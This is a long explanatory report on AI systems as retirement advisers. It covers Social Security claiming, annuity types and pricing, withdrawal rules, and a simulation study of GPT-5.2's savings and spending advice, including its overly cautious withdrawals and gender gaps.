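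The systems were better at recommending when to claim than at estimating how much the choice was worth. Gemini recommended that Allen wait until 70, as the program did. Claude and Perplexity both correctly recommended that James, who is 62, claim at once, because his wife and disabled adult son can draw benefits on his record only after he does. His case is hard, and the stock advice to wait until 70 would have been wrong. Kotlikoff's verdict that AI advice is "worse than worthless" does not fit these results.

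Jane's case is more worrying, because the error could lead her to turn down a job. She claimed at 62. If she goes back to work before 67, the SSA withholds $1 of benefits for every $2 she earns above a yearly limit, and later raises her benefit to make up for it. ChatGPT left out both rules and considered only how her new earnings would affect her average pay. Claude and Perplexity included both rules. None of the three mentioned that she could suspend her benefit at 67 and restart it at 70 with a 24 percent increase.

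One of Kotlikoff's benchmark results looks doubtful. When he lowered Allen's age at death to 80, he reported that waiting until 70 was worth $424 more than claiming at 62, while Gemini's answer put claiming at 62 ahead by $86,000. At the interest and inflation rates he specified, the benefit formula gives a break-even age of nearly 84, so a man who dies at 80 should do better by claiming early. Gemini seems to have been right that claiming early was better, but to have overstated the difference.

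Kotlikoff also reports that the systems repeatedly mentioned break-even ages. He blames training text from financial firms that want to keep clients' savings under management. His test cannot establish that this text is the cause, since journalists and the SSA have also used break-even ages.

There are also scattered reports of AI models applying outdated rules. AMAC, a membership group for older Americans, described an early ChatGPT answer that relied on a spousal loophole Congress had already closed. A user of Google's developer forum complained in *Massive miss in calculating Social Security benefits* that a Google model had applied a benefit reduction repealed in January 2025.

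The SSA's own AI phone bot can also fail. The advocacy group AARP called it about 25 times in late 2025. According to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, the bot could not answer some basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and it sometimes confused retirement benefits with a separate program for people with low incomes. AARP described its test as unscientific.

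None of this shows how often current models give bad claiming advice. A useful test would specify the model versions, repeat each question in different words, cover many kinds of household, and check the answers against more than one calculator. It would also record whether the system asked for missing facts before it answered.

### What an adviser has to ask

In *I Asked ChatGPT the Best Way To Claim Social Security* (Beck, 2026), a financial planner reviewed ChatGPT's recommendation to wait until 70 and objected that it was one-size-fits-all. The objection is fair, though planners have an interest in making it. Kiplinger's *How to Fact-Check AI Financial Advice in 7 Steps* suggests asking a chatbot the same question with and without personal details, and distrusting the advice if it barely changes. This test works only if the client knows which details matter, so the AI adviser should ask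 for them.

| What to ask about | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date of birth, and any benefits already started | They determine the full retirement age and the remaining options |
| Current and past marriages | A spouse, widow or ex-spouse may qualify on someone else's record; a divorced person generally needs ten years of marriage |
| Both spouses' earnings records | The larger benefit sets the survivor's income |
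| Children who depend on the client | Some can receive benefits only after the parent claims |
| Health of both spouses | Delay can pay if either one lives a long time |
| Plans to work | Earnings before full retirement age can reduce the checks for a while |
| Savings, pensions and debts | They show whether the client can afford to wait |
| Aid that depends on income | Larger checks may reduce it |

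The same fact can favor claiming early or waiting, depending on the client's other circumstances. Paul's heart condition would be a reason to claim early if he were single, but it may be a reason to wait if his spouse, Denise, is healthy and will depend on his benefit. If a client won't share some information, the adviser can still explain how it would change the answer. The client can also copy her earnings from her SSA statement, which is safer than relying on a model's estimate.

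### Undoing a claim

A decision to wait is easy to reverse. The woman with the $2,000 benefit can claim in any later month. Once she is past 67, she can also ask for up to six months of back payments, at the lower rate for the earlier start date.

Claiming is much harder to reverse. If she withdraws her application within the twelve-month limit, she must repay all the benefits she and her family received on her record, including money the SSA withheld for taxes and Medicare premiums. Family members who would lose benefits must agree in writing. After eleven checks of $1,400, she would owe at least $15,400, and someone who claimed because she was short of cash is unlikely to have it.

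Once the twelve months are up, she can make up only part of the loss. If she suspends her $1,400 benefit from 67 to 70, it grows by 24 percent to $1,736, which is $744 a month less than if she had first claimed at 70. Payments to a spouse or child on her record generally stop during the suspension. Going back to work before 67 can also reverse much of the reduction, as in Jane's case, but few people would take a job for that reason.

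An AI agent with access to her accounts could commit her to all this after misreading one message. "Sort out my Social Security" might mean that she wants an estimate. The agent should therefore prepare the application but not file it until it has shown her the start month, the monthly amount, what she would get at 67 and 70, and what a surviving spouse would receive. It should also tell her the deadline for withdrawing the application and what she would have to repay if she did. She should then enter the start month herself, because people tend to click "yes" at the end of a long form without reading it.

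Waiting a few days between that step and filing usually wouldn't delay her benefits, since the SSA accepts applications up to four months before benefits begin. The agent could also remind her in the tenth month that she can still withdraw her application, while she has time to find the money.

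## Advice on turning savings into an annuity

Retirees can increase their income for life by waiting to claim Social Security or by buying an annuity from an insurer. However, insurers use the word "annuity" for products with very different costs and purposes.

### How pooling raises the payout

Suppose 100 men aged 85 each put $1,000 into a fund that earns 4 percent, and agree that those still alive in a year will share it. Eight will die during the year, at the death rate for American men of that age given in *New Evidence on the Money's Worth of Immediate and Deferred Individual Annuities* (Poterba and Solomon, 2021). The other 92 split $104,000 and get $1,130 each, a return of 13 percent. A bond would have paid 4 percent, and the extra 9 points come from the shares of the men who died. At 65, when fewer than two men in 100 die within a year, the same arrangement would return just under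 6 percent. A life annuity repeats this pooling every year, so the benefit grows with age.

In May 2024, a 65-year-old man with $100,000 could buy an annuity paying $7,740 a year for exactly twenty years, or one paying $7,656 a year for life. If he chose the lifetime annuity, he would give up $84 a year until he turned 85, but the payments would continue for as long as he lived. They would stop when he died, whereas the twenty-year annuity would pay his heirs for the rest of its term.

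### Four kinds of annuity

An immediate annuity turns a lump sum into monthly payments that start almost at once. With a deferred income annuity, the payments start years later. A 65-year-old man could spend $100,000 on a deferred annuity that pays $60,240 a year from age 85, but he would get nothing if he died at 84.

A variable annuity puts the money into funds that the buyer picks. A fixed indexed annuity protects the buyer from market losses and credits interest based on a stock index, often up to a cap. With a cap of 8 percent, the buyer earns 8 percent in a year when the index rises 12 percent and nothing in a year when it falls 15 percent. The index usually leaves out dividends, and the insurer can usually lower the cap in later years.

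| Type | What the insurer guarantees | Yearly fees | Charge for leaving early | Typical commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Payments for life | None shown separately | Usually no way to leave | 1–4% |
| Deferred income | Payments for life from a later date | None shown separately | Usually no way to leave | 2–4% |
| Fixed indexed | No market losses | Often none, or about 1% with an income guarantee | Often about 10% at first, falling to zero over 7 to 10 years | 5–8% |
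| Variable | Nothing on the investments unless the buyer pays extra | 0.25–4.20% | Often about 7% at first, falling to zero over about 7 years | About 6% |

The fee and commission figures for variable annuities come from the sales study by Egan and colleagues. The other figures are rough norms, and contracts differ.

*The Annuity Puzzle Revisited* (Hershfield, Shu and colleagues, 2026) puts yearly sales of immediate lifetime annuities at about $15 billion and sales of other types at $500 billion. Most people who buy variable and indexed annuities use them to save. They can often add an income guarantee, which lets them withdraw a set amount for life even if the account runs out, but many never use it.

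These guarantees are easy to misread. Suppose a woman pays in $100,000, and each year the contract adds $7,000 to her benefit base, a figure used only to calculate withdrawals. After ten years the base is $170,000, and she can withdraw 5 percent of it, or $8,500, every year for life. But if her account holds $130,000, that is the most she can cash in. A chatbot would therefore be wrong to tell her that she was earning 7 percent a year.

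### What a buyer can expect to get back

The money's worth ratio is the expected value of an annuity's payments in today's money, divided by the premium:

money's worth = [sum over all years t of A × P(t) ÷ (1 + i)^t] ÷ premium

A is the yearly payment, P(t) is the chance that the buyer is alive in year t, and i is the interest rate. Suppose a $10,000 annuity pays $4,000 at the end of each of the next three years if the buyer is alive, and interest is 5 percent. For a buyer with a 90, 80 and 70 percent chance of reaching those dates, the expected payments are worth $3,429, $2,902 and $2,419 today. Their total, $8,750, divided by the $10,000 price gives a ratio of about 0.87. For a healthier buyer, with chances of 97, 93 and 89 percent, the ratio is 1.01.

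Poterba and Solomon made this calculation for annuities on sale in New York in May 2024, using the interest on Treasury bonds. Their results for 65-year-olds, per dollar of premium, are close to those in the example.

| Annuity | Man of average health | Man who is a typical buyer | Woman of average health | Woman who is a typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $0.87 | $1.01 | $0.92 | $1.01 |
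| Immediate, with 20 years of payments guaranteed | $0.95 | $1.00 | $0.96 | $1.00 |
| Payments start at 75 | $0.73 | $0.98 | $0.80 | $0.97 |
| Payments start at 85 | $0.59 | $1.02 | $0.69 | $1.00 |

People who buy annuities live longer than average, partly because they are richer and partly because people who know they are ill tend not to buy. About 68 percent of male buyers aged 65 can expect to reach 85, compared with 48 percent of all men that age. Insurers base their prices on the people who buy, so a buyer of average health helps pay for those who live longer, a problem economists call adverse selection. It matters most for payments that start late, because fewer people of average health live to collect them.

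A ratio of 0.87 does not make an annuity a bad purchase, since most insurance pays out less on average than it costs. The ratio also depends on the interest rate. Using the higher yields on medium-grade corporate bonds lowers it to 0.80 for a man of average health and 0.91 for a typical male buyer. Treasury yields seem more suitable for a buyer who wants a safe income, although an insurer's promise is slightly riskier than the government's.

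### The case for annuitizing everything

In 1965, Menahem Yaari showed that people who don't care about leaving money behind should, under certain assumptions, put all their savings into annuities. Such people get no benefit from money left over when they die, and with an annuity they give up that money in return for a higher income while they are alive.

Davidoff, Brown and Diamond showed in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* (2003) that Yaari's result holds under much weaker assumptions than he made. If people can buy an annuity version of every investment, it is enough that they don't want to leave a bequest and that each annuity pays survivors more than the matching ordinary investment. The annuity doesn't have to be fairly priced. In the pool of 85-year-olds, an insurer could keep half of the extra 9 points and each survivor would still do better than with a bond. The result also holds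 when people face risks other than an uncertain lifespan.

Most real annuities pay the same amount every month, whatever the buyer needs. Davidoff and colleagues found that when some kinds of annuity aren't available, a wide range of people still do best by putting some of their savings into annuities, but often not all. A large medical bill at 68 is a stronger reason to keep cash than one at 90, because someone with an annuity can save part of the payments before the later bill.

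Pooling adds less than 2 percentage points to a man's return at 65, and the insurer's costs can use up much of that. This gives people who don't need the income yet a reason to wait, and waiting also lets them learn more about their health. But they can't know what annuities will cost later. In January 2021, when interest rates were very low, $100,000 bought a 65-year-old man only $5,556 a year.

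### Why few people buy one

In 2022, only 3.5 percent of households headed by someone aged 65 to 74 owned an annuity that paid a lifetime income, according to Poterba and Solomon. Many of the others had good reasons not to own one. Parents may want to leave their savings to their children. A couple may need $100,000 for a nursing home in one year, and an annuity that pays $7,000 a year can't cover that. Social Security already gives most retirees an income for life, and for those with modest earnings it may replace enough of their pay. Spouses also insure each other to some extent, because whoever lives longer keeps what is left.

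Some people worry that the insurer will fail. State guaranty associations, which are not well known, protect annuity owners, typically up to $250,000. Others think it is unfair that an insurer keeps their money if they die early. Hershfield and colleagues report more interest in annuities among people who understand that this money helps pay the other buyers.

Many people also can't tell what an annuity is worth. *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities* (Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues, 2014) compared what people would pay for a lifetime income with what they would accept to give one up. People offered far less to buy it than they would accept to sell it, whereas someone who knew its value would give similar answers. Those who asked the most tended to offer the least. The gap was larger among people with less education, weaker number skills or less financial knowledge. The median selling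 price was close to the fair value, but many answers were far from it. The researchers ruled out the explanation that people overvalue what they already own. They concluded that people who can't work out a price will buy only if the price is low and sell only if it is high. An adviser therefore can't find out how much an annuity would help a client by asking what she would pay for it.

In a later study of about 4,000 adults, *Behavioral Impediments to Valuing Annuities*, the same research group found that people valued annuities less consistently when the choice was more complex. They did better when the researchers had them think about the annuity together with how fast they would spend their savings. *Failures of Contingent Reasoning in Annuitization Decisions* reports a similar result from an experiment with 3,038 people and real payoffs. The annuity always earned participants the most,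 but many turned it down because they overlooked how much less they would then need to save. Pointing out this effect on their savings helped, but describing the annuity as insurance against a bad outcome didn't. An AI adviser could therefore show a client her yearly income and remaining savings side by side, with and without the annuity.

Some retirees wish they had bought more protection against outliving their savings. Hurwitz and Mitchell, in *Financial regret at older ages and longevity awareness*, found that giving older Americans accurate survival odds raised regret about lacking a lifetime income by 43 percent. But no survey can include people who died early and would have lost money on an annuity.

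Several researchers in this field have ties to companies that sell annuities. Poterba is a trustee of one, Brown is a paid trustee of another, and Hershfield has consulted for a third. These ties don't affect Yaari's proof, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims that most retirees put too little of their savings into annuities.

### How advisers err in both directions

An agent who sells a $200,000 annuity might earn a commission of $4,000 if it is an immediate annuity and $14,000 if it is an indexed one. If a client asks him for a lifetime income, he has a reason to sell her the indexed annuity, which ties up her money for ten years and which she may never turn into income. An adviser who charges a percentage of the assets he manages has a reason to discourage her from buying any annuity. He can tell her that annuities have high fees and complicated terms, which is true of many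 variable annuities but not of a plain immediate one. She may conclude that experts disagree about annuities, even though the two advisers are thinking of different products.

Advisers' lack of knowledge also affects their advice. Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025), in *How Longevity and Health Information Shapes Financial Advice*, tested how 1,151 American financial advisers responded to information about a client. The advisers were much less likely to recommend annuitizing when they learned that the client was seriously ill, which is usually right. But a quarter of them failed to recognize annuities as a source of stable income. A chatbot could learn to overlook this benefit, or to recommend annuities to seriously ill clients, from articles that insurers and money managers publish.

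### Comparing an annuity with delaying Social Security

Suppose Paul and Denise want an extra $800 a month, starting now, for as long as either of them lives. Paul could claim Social Security today, and they could buy an annuity that covers them both for about $145,000, based on the average price for a 65-year-old couple in May 2024. Or Paul could wait until 70 for a check that is about $800 larger. Until then, they would take $3,220 a month from savings in place of his benefit, for a total of about $155,000. If those savings earn 2 percent more than inflation, the couple would need to set aside only about $149,000.

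The two plans cost nearly the same, but only Social Security rises with prices. Hershfield and colleagues describe inflation-linked annuities as scarce and expensive. Waiting is also easier to reverse. If they both died within four years, their heirs would get whatever remained of the $149,000, but nothing from an annuity without a guarantee.

The main risk of delaying Social Security is that Congress lets benefits fall. A 22 percent cut would reduce the extra $800 to about $620. With inflation at 3 percent, the annuity's fixed payment would be worth less than that after about nine years. Higher interest rates could change the comparison, because insurers would then pay more per dollar while the reward for delaying stayed the same.

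For most healthy couples with enough savings, delaying the larger Social Security benefit should therefore come before buying an annuity. An adviser who recommends an annuity to someone who has just claimed early should explain why. But delaying isn't an option after 70, and it may not give people all the income they want.

### Choosing an annuity for Paul and Denise

An AI adviser would first have to work out how much income Paul and Denise lack. If Paul waits until 70 and Denise claims at 67, they will eventually get $4,720 a month and spend $5,000. At the May 2024 price, an annuity to fill the $280 gap would cost about $51,000, a tenth of their savings. If both claimed now, the gap would be $1,370 and the annuity would cost about $248,000. Hershfield and colleagues discuss a proposal to put 20 percent of 401(k) savings above a threshold into an annuity at 67 by default. This might be a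 reasonable starting point for people who get no advice, but an adviser who knows a couple's budget can do better.

The couple want a simple lifetime income, so an immediate annuity suits them better than an indexed or variable one. They would then have to decide whose life it covers. For $100,000, a 65-year-old man could get $7,656 a year for life, and a couple could get $6,636 a year until both had died. A tool that picked the highest payment would leave Denise with nothing from the annuity if Paul died first. Given his heart condition, they could also consider an annuity on her life alone, which would pay $7,356 a year. If she died first, the payments would stop, but Paul would still have his own Social Security.

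An AI adviser also needs current quotes from several insurers. In October 2025, insurers in New York offered a 65-year-old man between $583 and $655 a month for $100,000, according to Poterba and Solomon. Over twenty years, the lowest offer would pay him over $17,000 less than the highest. A language model can't know current prices from its training. One that relied on articles from early 2021 would have understated the average payout in May 2024 by more than a quarter. The adviser should also check whether the client's workplace plan offers an annuity. Workplace annuities must pay men and women the same, so a woman may get more from one than from an individual contract.

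The highest quote doesn't necessarily come from a weak insurer. In the May 2024 comparison, the company that paid the most had better credit ratings than the one that paid the least. The adviser should still check the ratings and the limit in the client's state, and it could suggest splitting a large purchase between insurers to keep each part under that limit.

### Tests of language models

Published studies have tested chatbots on several retirement questions, but none seems to have tested their advice on annuities directly. Choukhmane and colleagues let their simulated clients choose among bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets, but not an annuity. Every simulated life also ended by 90, so the study would have missed much of an annuity's value even if it had included one. Another team tested seven chatbots on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and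 portfolios, according to the Star-Telegram.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that the advice left retirees spending too little. This matters for annuities because a guaranteed income can make it safer for retirees to spend the rest of their savings. A useful test would check whether a model raises annuities with a healthy widow who is afraid to spend, and whether it advises against buying one when the client is single and seriously ill. It should also include a client who asks about "an annuity" without knowing that there are several kinds, and fail any model that answers before finding out which kind she means.

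### Free-look periods

Buyers can return an annuity during a short free-look period, which generally starts when they receive the contract. The period is usually ten days, but many states allow longer for older buyers or people replacing another annuity. California gives 30 days to buyers aged 60 and over. The refund is normally the full premium, but some states let the insurer return the current value of a variable annuity, so the buyer can lose money if markets have fallen.

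The free-look period, during which a buyer can cancel a new annuity, is long enough to notice that the contract leaves out a spouse or pays less than the quote. It is too short for most buyers to learn that they chose the wrong product, which they may not realize until they need cash or see how much inflation has eroded their payments. Canceling may also leave buyers worse off than before the purchase. Someone who gave up an old annuity to buy the new one may already have paid a surrender charge. If the money came from an IRA, it has to go back into a retirement account, or the buyer could owe income tax on all of it.

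An AI agent could make the deadline easier to miss. If it accepts the contract by email on Paul's behalf, the ten days may start before he has read it. The agent should send him the contract the same day, tell him the last day he can return it, and check that the payment, start date and names match the quote he approved.

Insurers have a reason to resist much longer trial periods. Buyers who fell ill would take their money back, leaving the insurer with healthier customers whom it would have to pay for longer. Hershfield and colleagues suggest a limited exit window in which the insurer assesses the health of anyone who wants to leave.

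## Advice on how fast to spend savings

Few couples put all their savings into an annuity, so most have to decide how fast to spend the rest. Paul and Denise may run out of money in their eighties if they spend too quickly, but if they spend too slowly, they will miss out on things they could have afforded and may never realize it.

### Why early losses do the most damage

Suppose their $500,000 earns 2 percent a year above inflation and they spend $25,600 a year in today's money. The savings will last 25 years. Suppose instead that the portfolio loses 30 percent in one of those years and earns 2 percent in all the others. If the loss comes in the last year, they will be about $8,000 short that year. If it comes in the first year, they will run out of money in the sixteenth. The average return is the same in both cases, but the early loss reduces the whole $500,000, while the late one reduces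 only the little that remains. Financial planners call this sequence risk.

Stocks and bonds both fell in 2022, which made it a bad year to retire. According to the investment research firm Morningstar, people who started with the popular 4 percent rule have since had lower odds of making their savings last than those who followed the firm's more cautious estimate.

### The 4 percent rule and later estimates

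The financial adviser William Bengen published the research behind the rule in 1994. He looked for the highest withdrawal rate at which savings would have lasted through even the worst 30-year stretch of American market history. Under his rule, Paul and Denise would take 4 percent of their starting balance, or $20,000, in the first year. With inflation at 3 percent, they would take $20,600 in the second year, regardless of their investment returns. Three professors at Trinity University in Texas followed the same method in 1998 but put less emphasis on the worst case, as Retirement Researcher's *Safe Withdrawal Rates for Retirement and the Trinity Study* explains. They reported how often savings would have lasted at each rate.

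Bengen now recommends 4.7 percent, mainly because he spreads the money over more kinds of investment, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bill Bengen Boosts the “4% rule” to 4.7%* (2025). He told Bankrate that even this rate is "the worst-case scenario," so most past retirees could have spent more.

Morningstar uses forecasts instead of market history. Its latest estimate of a safe starting withdrawal rate is 4.1 percent for people retiring in 2027 (Arnott, 2026, *Why Starting Safe Withdrawal Rates Are Looking Better for 2027 Retirees*). That would give Paul and Denise $20,500 in the first year. For a portfolio with 40 percent in stocks, this rate carries an estimated one-in-ten chance of running out of money within 30 years.

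Morningstar's safe withdrawal rate was 3.3 percent for 2022 and has changed every year since, mostly because bond yields have risen. Benz (2026), in *Morningstar’s Safe Withdrawal Rate Went Up. Should You Change Your Retirement Spending?*, warns people who have already retired not to reset their withdrawals to each new rate, because it applies to someone just starting a 30-year retirement. A person with 20 years ahead can take more than 5 percent. A chatbot that searches the web for the current safe rate could easily give an 80-year-old the rate meant for a new retiree.

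No fixed percentage suits a couple who delay Social Security. If Paul waits until 70 and Denise until 67, they will need $60,000 a year from savings for three years, which is 12 percent of their savings in the first year, and $42,000 in the fourth. But at a 2 percent real return, they will have about $312,000 when Paul turns 70, and will then need only $3,360 a year from it. An AI adviser that treated 4 percent as a limit would wrongly tell them that they couldn't afford to wait.

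### Spreading savings over a fixed period

Another method is to choose how many years the money must last and spend the same amount in each:

yearly spending = S × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

In the formula, S is the savings, r is the yearly return after inflation, and n is the number of years. For savings of $500,000, a 2 percent return and 25 years, it gives a yearly withdrawal of $10,000 ÷ 0.3905, or about $25,600. That is 28 percent more than the $20,000 from the 4 percent rule. At the same return, a retiree who withdrew $20,000 a year would have about $180,000 left after 25 years and would run out after 35.

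Spending more would expose the couple to more risk. After 25 years, when Paul would be 91 and Denise 89, either could still be alive, but their savings would be gone. Nothing would be left for a nursing home or their heirs. If their investments only kept up with inflation, the savings would run out in the twentieth year. Inflation-protected government bonds could remove most of the investment risk, and an annuity that starts at 85 could provide income if either of them lived a long time, but either choice would change how much the couple could spend.

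### Rules that adjust to the market

Flexible rules let retirees start with a higher withdrawal rate because they cut spending after losses. The table shows how several of these rules would affect spending if savings fell from $500,000 to $400,000 in a year, ignoring inflation. The 5 percent starting rate is only for illustration.

| Rule | How it sets spending | First year | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
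| 4 percent rule | The first year's amount plus inflation | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Constant percentage | 5% of the current balance | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Endowment | 5% of the average balance over ten years | $25,000 | $24,500 |
| Floor and ceiling | 5% of the balance, but never cut by more than 2.5% a year | $25,000 | $24,375 |
| Guardrails | The same amount until the estimated chance of success leaves a set range | $25,000 | Lower if the chance has dropped too far |

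Morningstar attributes the floor-and-ceiling rule to Vanguard and the endowment rule to universities. In Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025), flexible spending raised the safe starting rate from 3.9 percent to as much as 5.7 percent. For Paul and Denise, that would raise the first-year withdrawal from $19,500 to as much as $28,500. They could probably manage some cuts after a bad year because Social Security will cover most of their bills, but someone who pays rent from savings might not be able to.

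These rules require a new calculation every year, which many people would put off. Software could do it reliably if it used the same rule each time.

### Required minimum distributions

American tax law also requires people with traditional retirement accounts to withdraw a minimum amount each year from age 73, or from 75 if they were born in 1960 or later, as Paul and Denise were. The minimum is the balance at the end of the previous year divided by a number from an official table, which is 24.6 at age 75. On a balance of $400,000, the first withdrawal would be about $16,260. Anyone who missed it entirely would owe a penalty of up to 25 percent, or $4,065, though correcting the mistake promptly reduces the rate to 10 percent.

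| Age | Required share of the balance | Share that would spread the money evenly to age 95, at a 2% real return |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | None | 4.6% |
| 75 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| 80 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 85 | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| 90 | 8.2% | 21.2% |

From 75 on, someone who withdrew only 4 percent of such an account each year would be withdrawing less than the law requires. The law makes people withdraw the money and pay tax on it, but they don't have to spend it. Money.ca's *Morningstar just lowered the 4% rule to 3.9%* warns that Canada's compulsory withdrawals can force spending above the recommended rate, but Canadians can also reinvest what is left after tax. An AI adviser should distinguish between withdrawing money and spending it.

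### A simulated lifetime of following GPT-5.2

To simulate GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had each of their 1,000 respondents write three messages: one describing their situation, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. Dropping unusable answers left 952 people. Their three messages totaled 97 words on average, and fewer than half of them mentioned a dollar amount.

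The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who started at 22 with no savings and retired at 65. For each year of a person's life, the program picked the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and job status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, without any memory of earlier years. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment. The program drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, then moved on to the next year.

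The advice was a clear improvement on what the respondents were doing. A third of them owned no stocks, and the average respondent held about 30 percent of their savings in stocks. Nearly all the simulated people who took the advice every year owned stocks, and at some ages their share in stocks was as much as 40 percentage points higher than the respondents'. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings, while nearly all the simulated people had passed that amount by age 30. When a message raised worries about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 sensibly recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks.

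These gains built up over years of following the advice. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to the respondents' real finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Where the advice fell short

More than 98 percent of the withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended for retirees were 4 percent of their savings or less. Almost nobody in the researchers' life-cycle model withdrew so little. Unlike many human advisers, GPT-5.2 did not earn a fee based on the client's assets.

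Some of the 98 percent comes from how the researchers converted GPT-5.2's words into numbers. When it mentioned the 4 percent rule, they simulated withdrawing 4 percent of the current balance each year, whereas Bengen's rule fixes the amount at the start. When an answer gave no figure for spending or saving, they assumed the person withdrew nothing. But the researchers also ran a version in which they gave GPT-5.2 all the person's finances and had it answer in dollar amounts. In that version, 92 percent of withdrawals were still at or below 4 percent, so the conversion explains only a small part of the result.

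GPT-5.2 also advised people to save too much before they retired. Employed people in their early sixties who had followed its advice had an average of $2.1 million and were spending about $53,000 a year. The researchers calculated how patient someone would have to be to choose this. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. Standard values are slightly below 1, but the advice implied 1.034, which would mean that a person of 65 cared almost twice as much about living well at 85 as about living well now. Advice from two other models also implied values above 1, with 1.054 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

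Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even though many had enough savings to avoid it. Many real people do the same, although savings are meant for such times.

The advice on rebalancing was also weak. When market movements changed someone's mix of stocks and bonds, GPT-5.2's advice left almost all of the change in place, while households in an earlier study reversed about half of it. GPT-5.2 tended to say where new savings should go and seldom told people to move what they already had. A retiree has no new savings, so this advice would never restore the mix. If a couple started with half their money in stocks and the stocks doubled while the bonds stayed flat, they would have two thirds in stocks. A 30 percent fall in the stock market would then cost them 20 percent of their savings instead of 15.

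GPT-5.2 also sometimes named particular products. Vanguard products appeared in 7 percent of answers, iShares funds in 3.4 percent, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of respondents had mentioned a specific fund or stock symbol. Vanguard's index funds are cheap, and the study gives no sign that anyone paid for these mentions. Still, a model that millions of people consult could shift a lot of money toward the companies it names.

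### Different advice for different people

The researchers repeated the simulation using only messages from women, then only messages from men. People who followed the advice given to women had $60,000 less at age 60, a difference of about 4 percent. The two groups saved almost the same amount, but GPT-5.2 recommended about 3 percentage points less in stocks to women. At a 4 percent withdrawal rate, $60,000 provides $2,400 a year in retirement.

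To find out why, the researchers took the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single round of advice, GPT-5.2 recommended 1.5 points less in diversified stock funds for women labeled as women than for men labeled as men. About two thirds of this gap came from differences in what they wrote. Women mentioned debt and safe accounts more often, and men wrote more about stocks. The other third came from the label alone, which is harder to justify because the finances and questions were identical. Adding a person's race made no clear difference.

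People who got at least one of five financial questions wrong also received advice that left them with about 4 percent less at age 60, because it put less of their money in stocks. Those who had not recently used AI for financial advice ended up with nearly 6 percent less, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less. That group included 97 of the 132 retired respondents. These gaps all cover working life only, so they don't show whether a widow and a widower with the same savings would get different advice on withdrawals.

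### What a structured prompt improved

Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, instructing GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The prompt included the person's income and balances and the assumptions to use for returns, taxes and life expectancy. With this prompt, fewer withdrawals were at or below 4 percent, people spent more of their savings in retirement, and they cut back less after losing a job. The implied discount factor fell to 0.990, which is in the normal range, but rebalancing did not improve.

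The prompt also said that the client was single and did not care about wealth after death. This could explain some of the faster spending, but the study did not test its effect separately. The version in which 92 percent of withdrawals were at or below 4 percent shows that supplying the balances was not enough by itself. A company that runs an AI adviser could put most of this prompt in the adviser's instructions, so that clients would not have to know what to write. It should ask clients about bequests, however, rather than assume an answer.

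### Whether low withdrawals are a mistake

Many retirees who have savings already spend them slowly. In *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* (2025), David Blanchett and Michael Finke found that retirees spend about 80 percent of income that lasts for life, such as Social Security, but only about half of what is available from other sources. The average 65-year-old couple withdraws 2.1 percent of its savings a year, according to 401k Specialist's *Retirees Choose Saving, Not Spending, in Retirement*. That figure covers married people with at least $100,000, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *Why the 4% Rule is More Like the 2% Rule* (2025). At 2.1 percent, Paul and Denise would take $10,500 a year. The asset manager BlackRock found that most of the retirees it studied barely touched their savings over almost two decades.

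Blanchett and Finke (2025) argue that guaranteed income makes people more willing to spend. That conclusion suits companies that sell annuities, and an annuity-industry group published this version of the research. Blanchett also works for the asset manager PGIM. Blanchett and Finke accept that some caution is reasonable because people may live longer than average, but they find that this doesn't fully explain how little retirees spend. Other retirees have little saved. In EBRI research reported in MarketWatch's *Standard of living drops in retirement as emergency savings lag* (2026), 35 percent said they had saved much less than they needed.

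A couple who took the full 4 percent would therefore spend nearly twice as much of their savings as the average couple does. Even if GPT-5.2's advice is too cautious by the standard of the life-cycle model, it could still get many people to spend more.

The life-cycle model also leaves out some good reasons for caution, such as wanting to leave money to children and having to pay for a nursing home. Morningstar's podcast episode *Spencer Look and Jack VanDerhei* (Arnott, 2026) lists long-term care and a longer life among the things a retirement plan has to allow for. Suppose Paul and Denise set aside $100,000 for care and spread the other $400,000 over 25 years at 2 percent. They could spend about $20,500 a year, slightly more than the $20,000 they could spend under the 4 percent rule. They would also know what the $100,000 was for, and could decide later to spend it or give it away.

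Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high savings target might be useful if people tend to fall short of it. This makes sense for a 40-year-old, but it would hurt retirees who already spend too little, because a retiree who falls short of a low spending target spends even less.

The evidence is thinnest for the oldest clients. Only 8 percent of the study's respondents were in their seventies, and none were over 80. When the program simulated an 85-year-old, it used a message from a younger retiree, who probably wrote little about widowhood or failing health.

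Withdrawing 4 percent of savings a year is defensible at 66, especially for a couple with no other money set aside for care. At 85, the same rate applied to what remains is much harder to defend unless the client wants to leave a large bequest. An adviser should raise the rate as the client's life expectancy shortens, and ask what any unspent money is for.

### When an agent repeats the decision every year

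An AI agent that managed the couple's withdrawals would make this decision about 25 times. Some of its errors would be random. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted each person's messages five times, the recommended yearly spending typically varied by about $3,200 (the median standard deviation). The agent might raise Paul and Denise's withdrawals one year and cut them the next for no reason. That would make planning hard, but the errors would partly cancel out.

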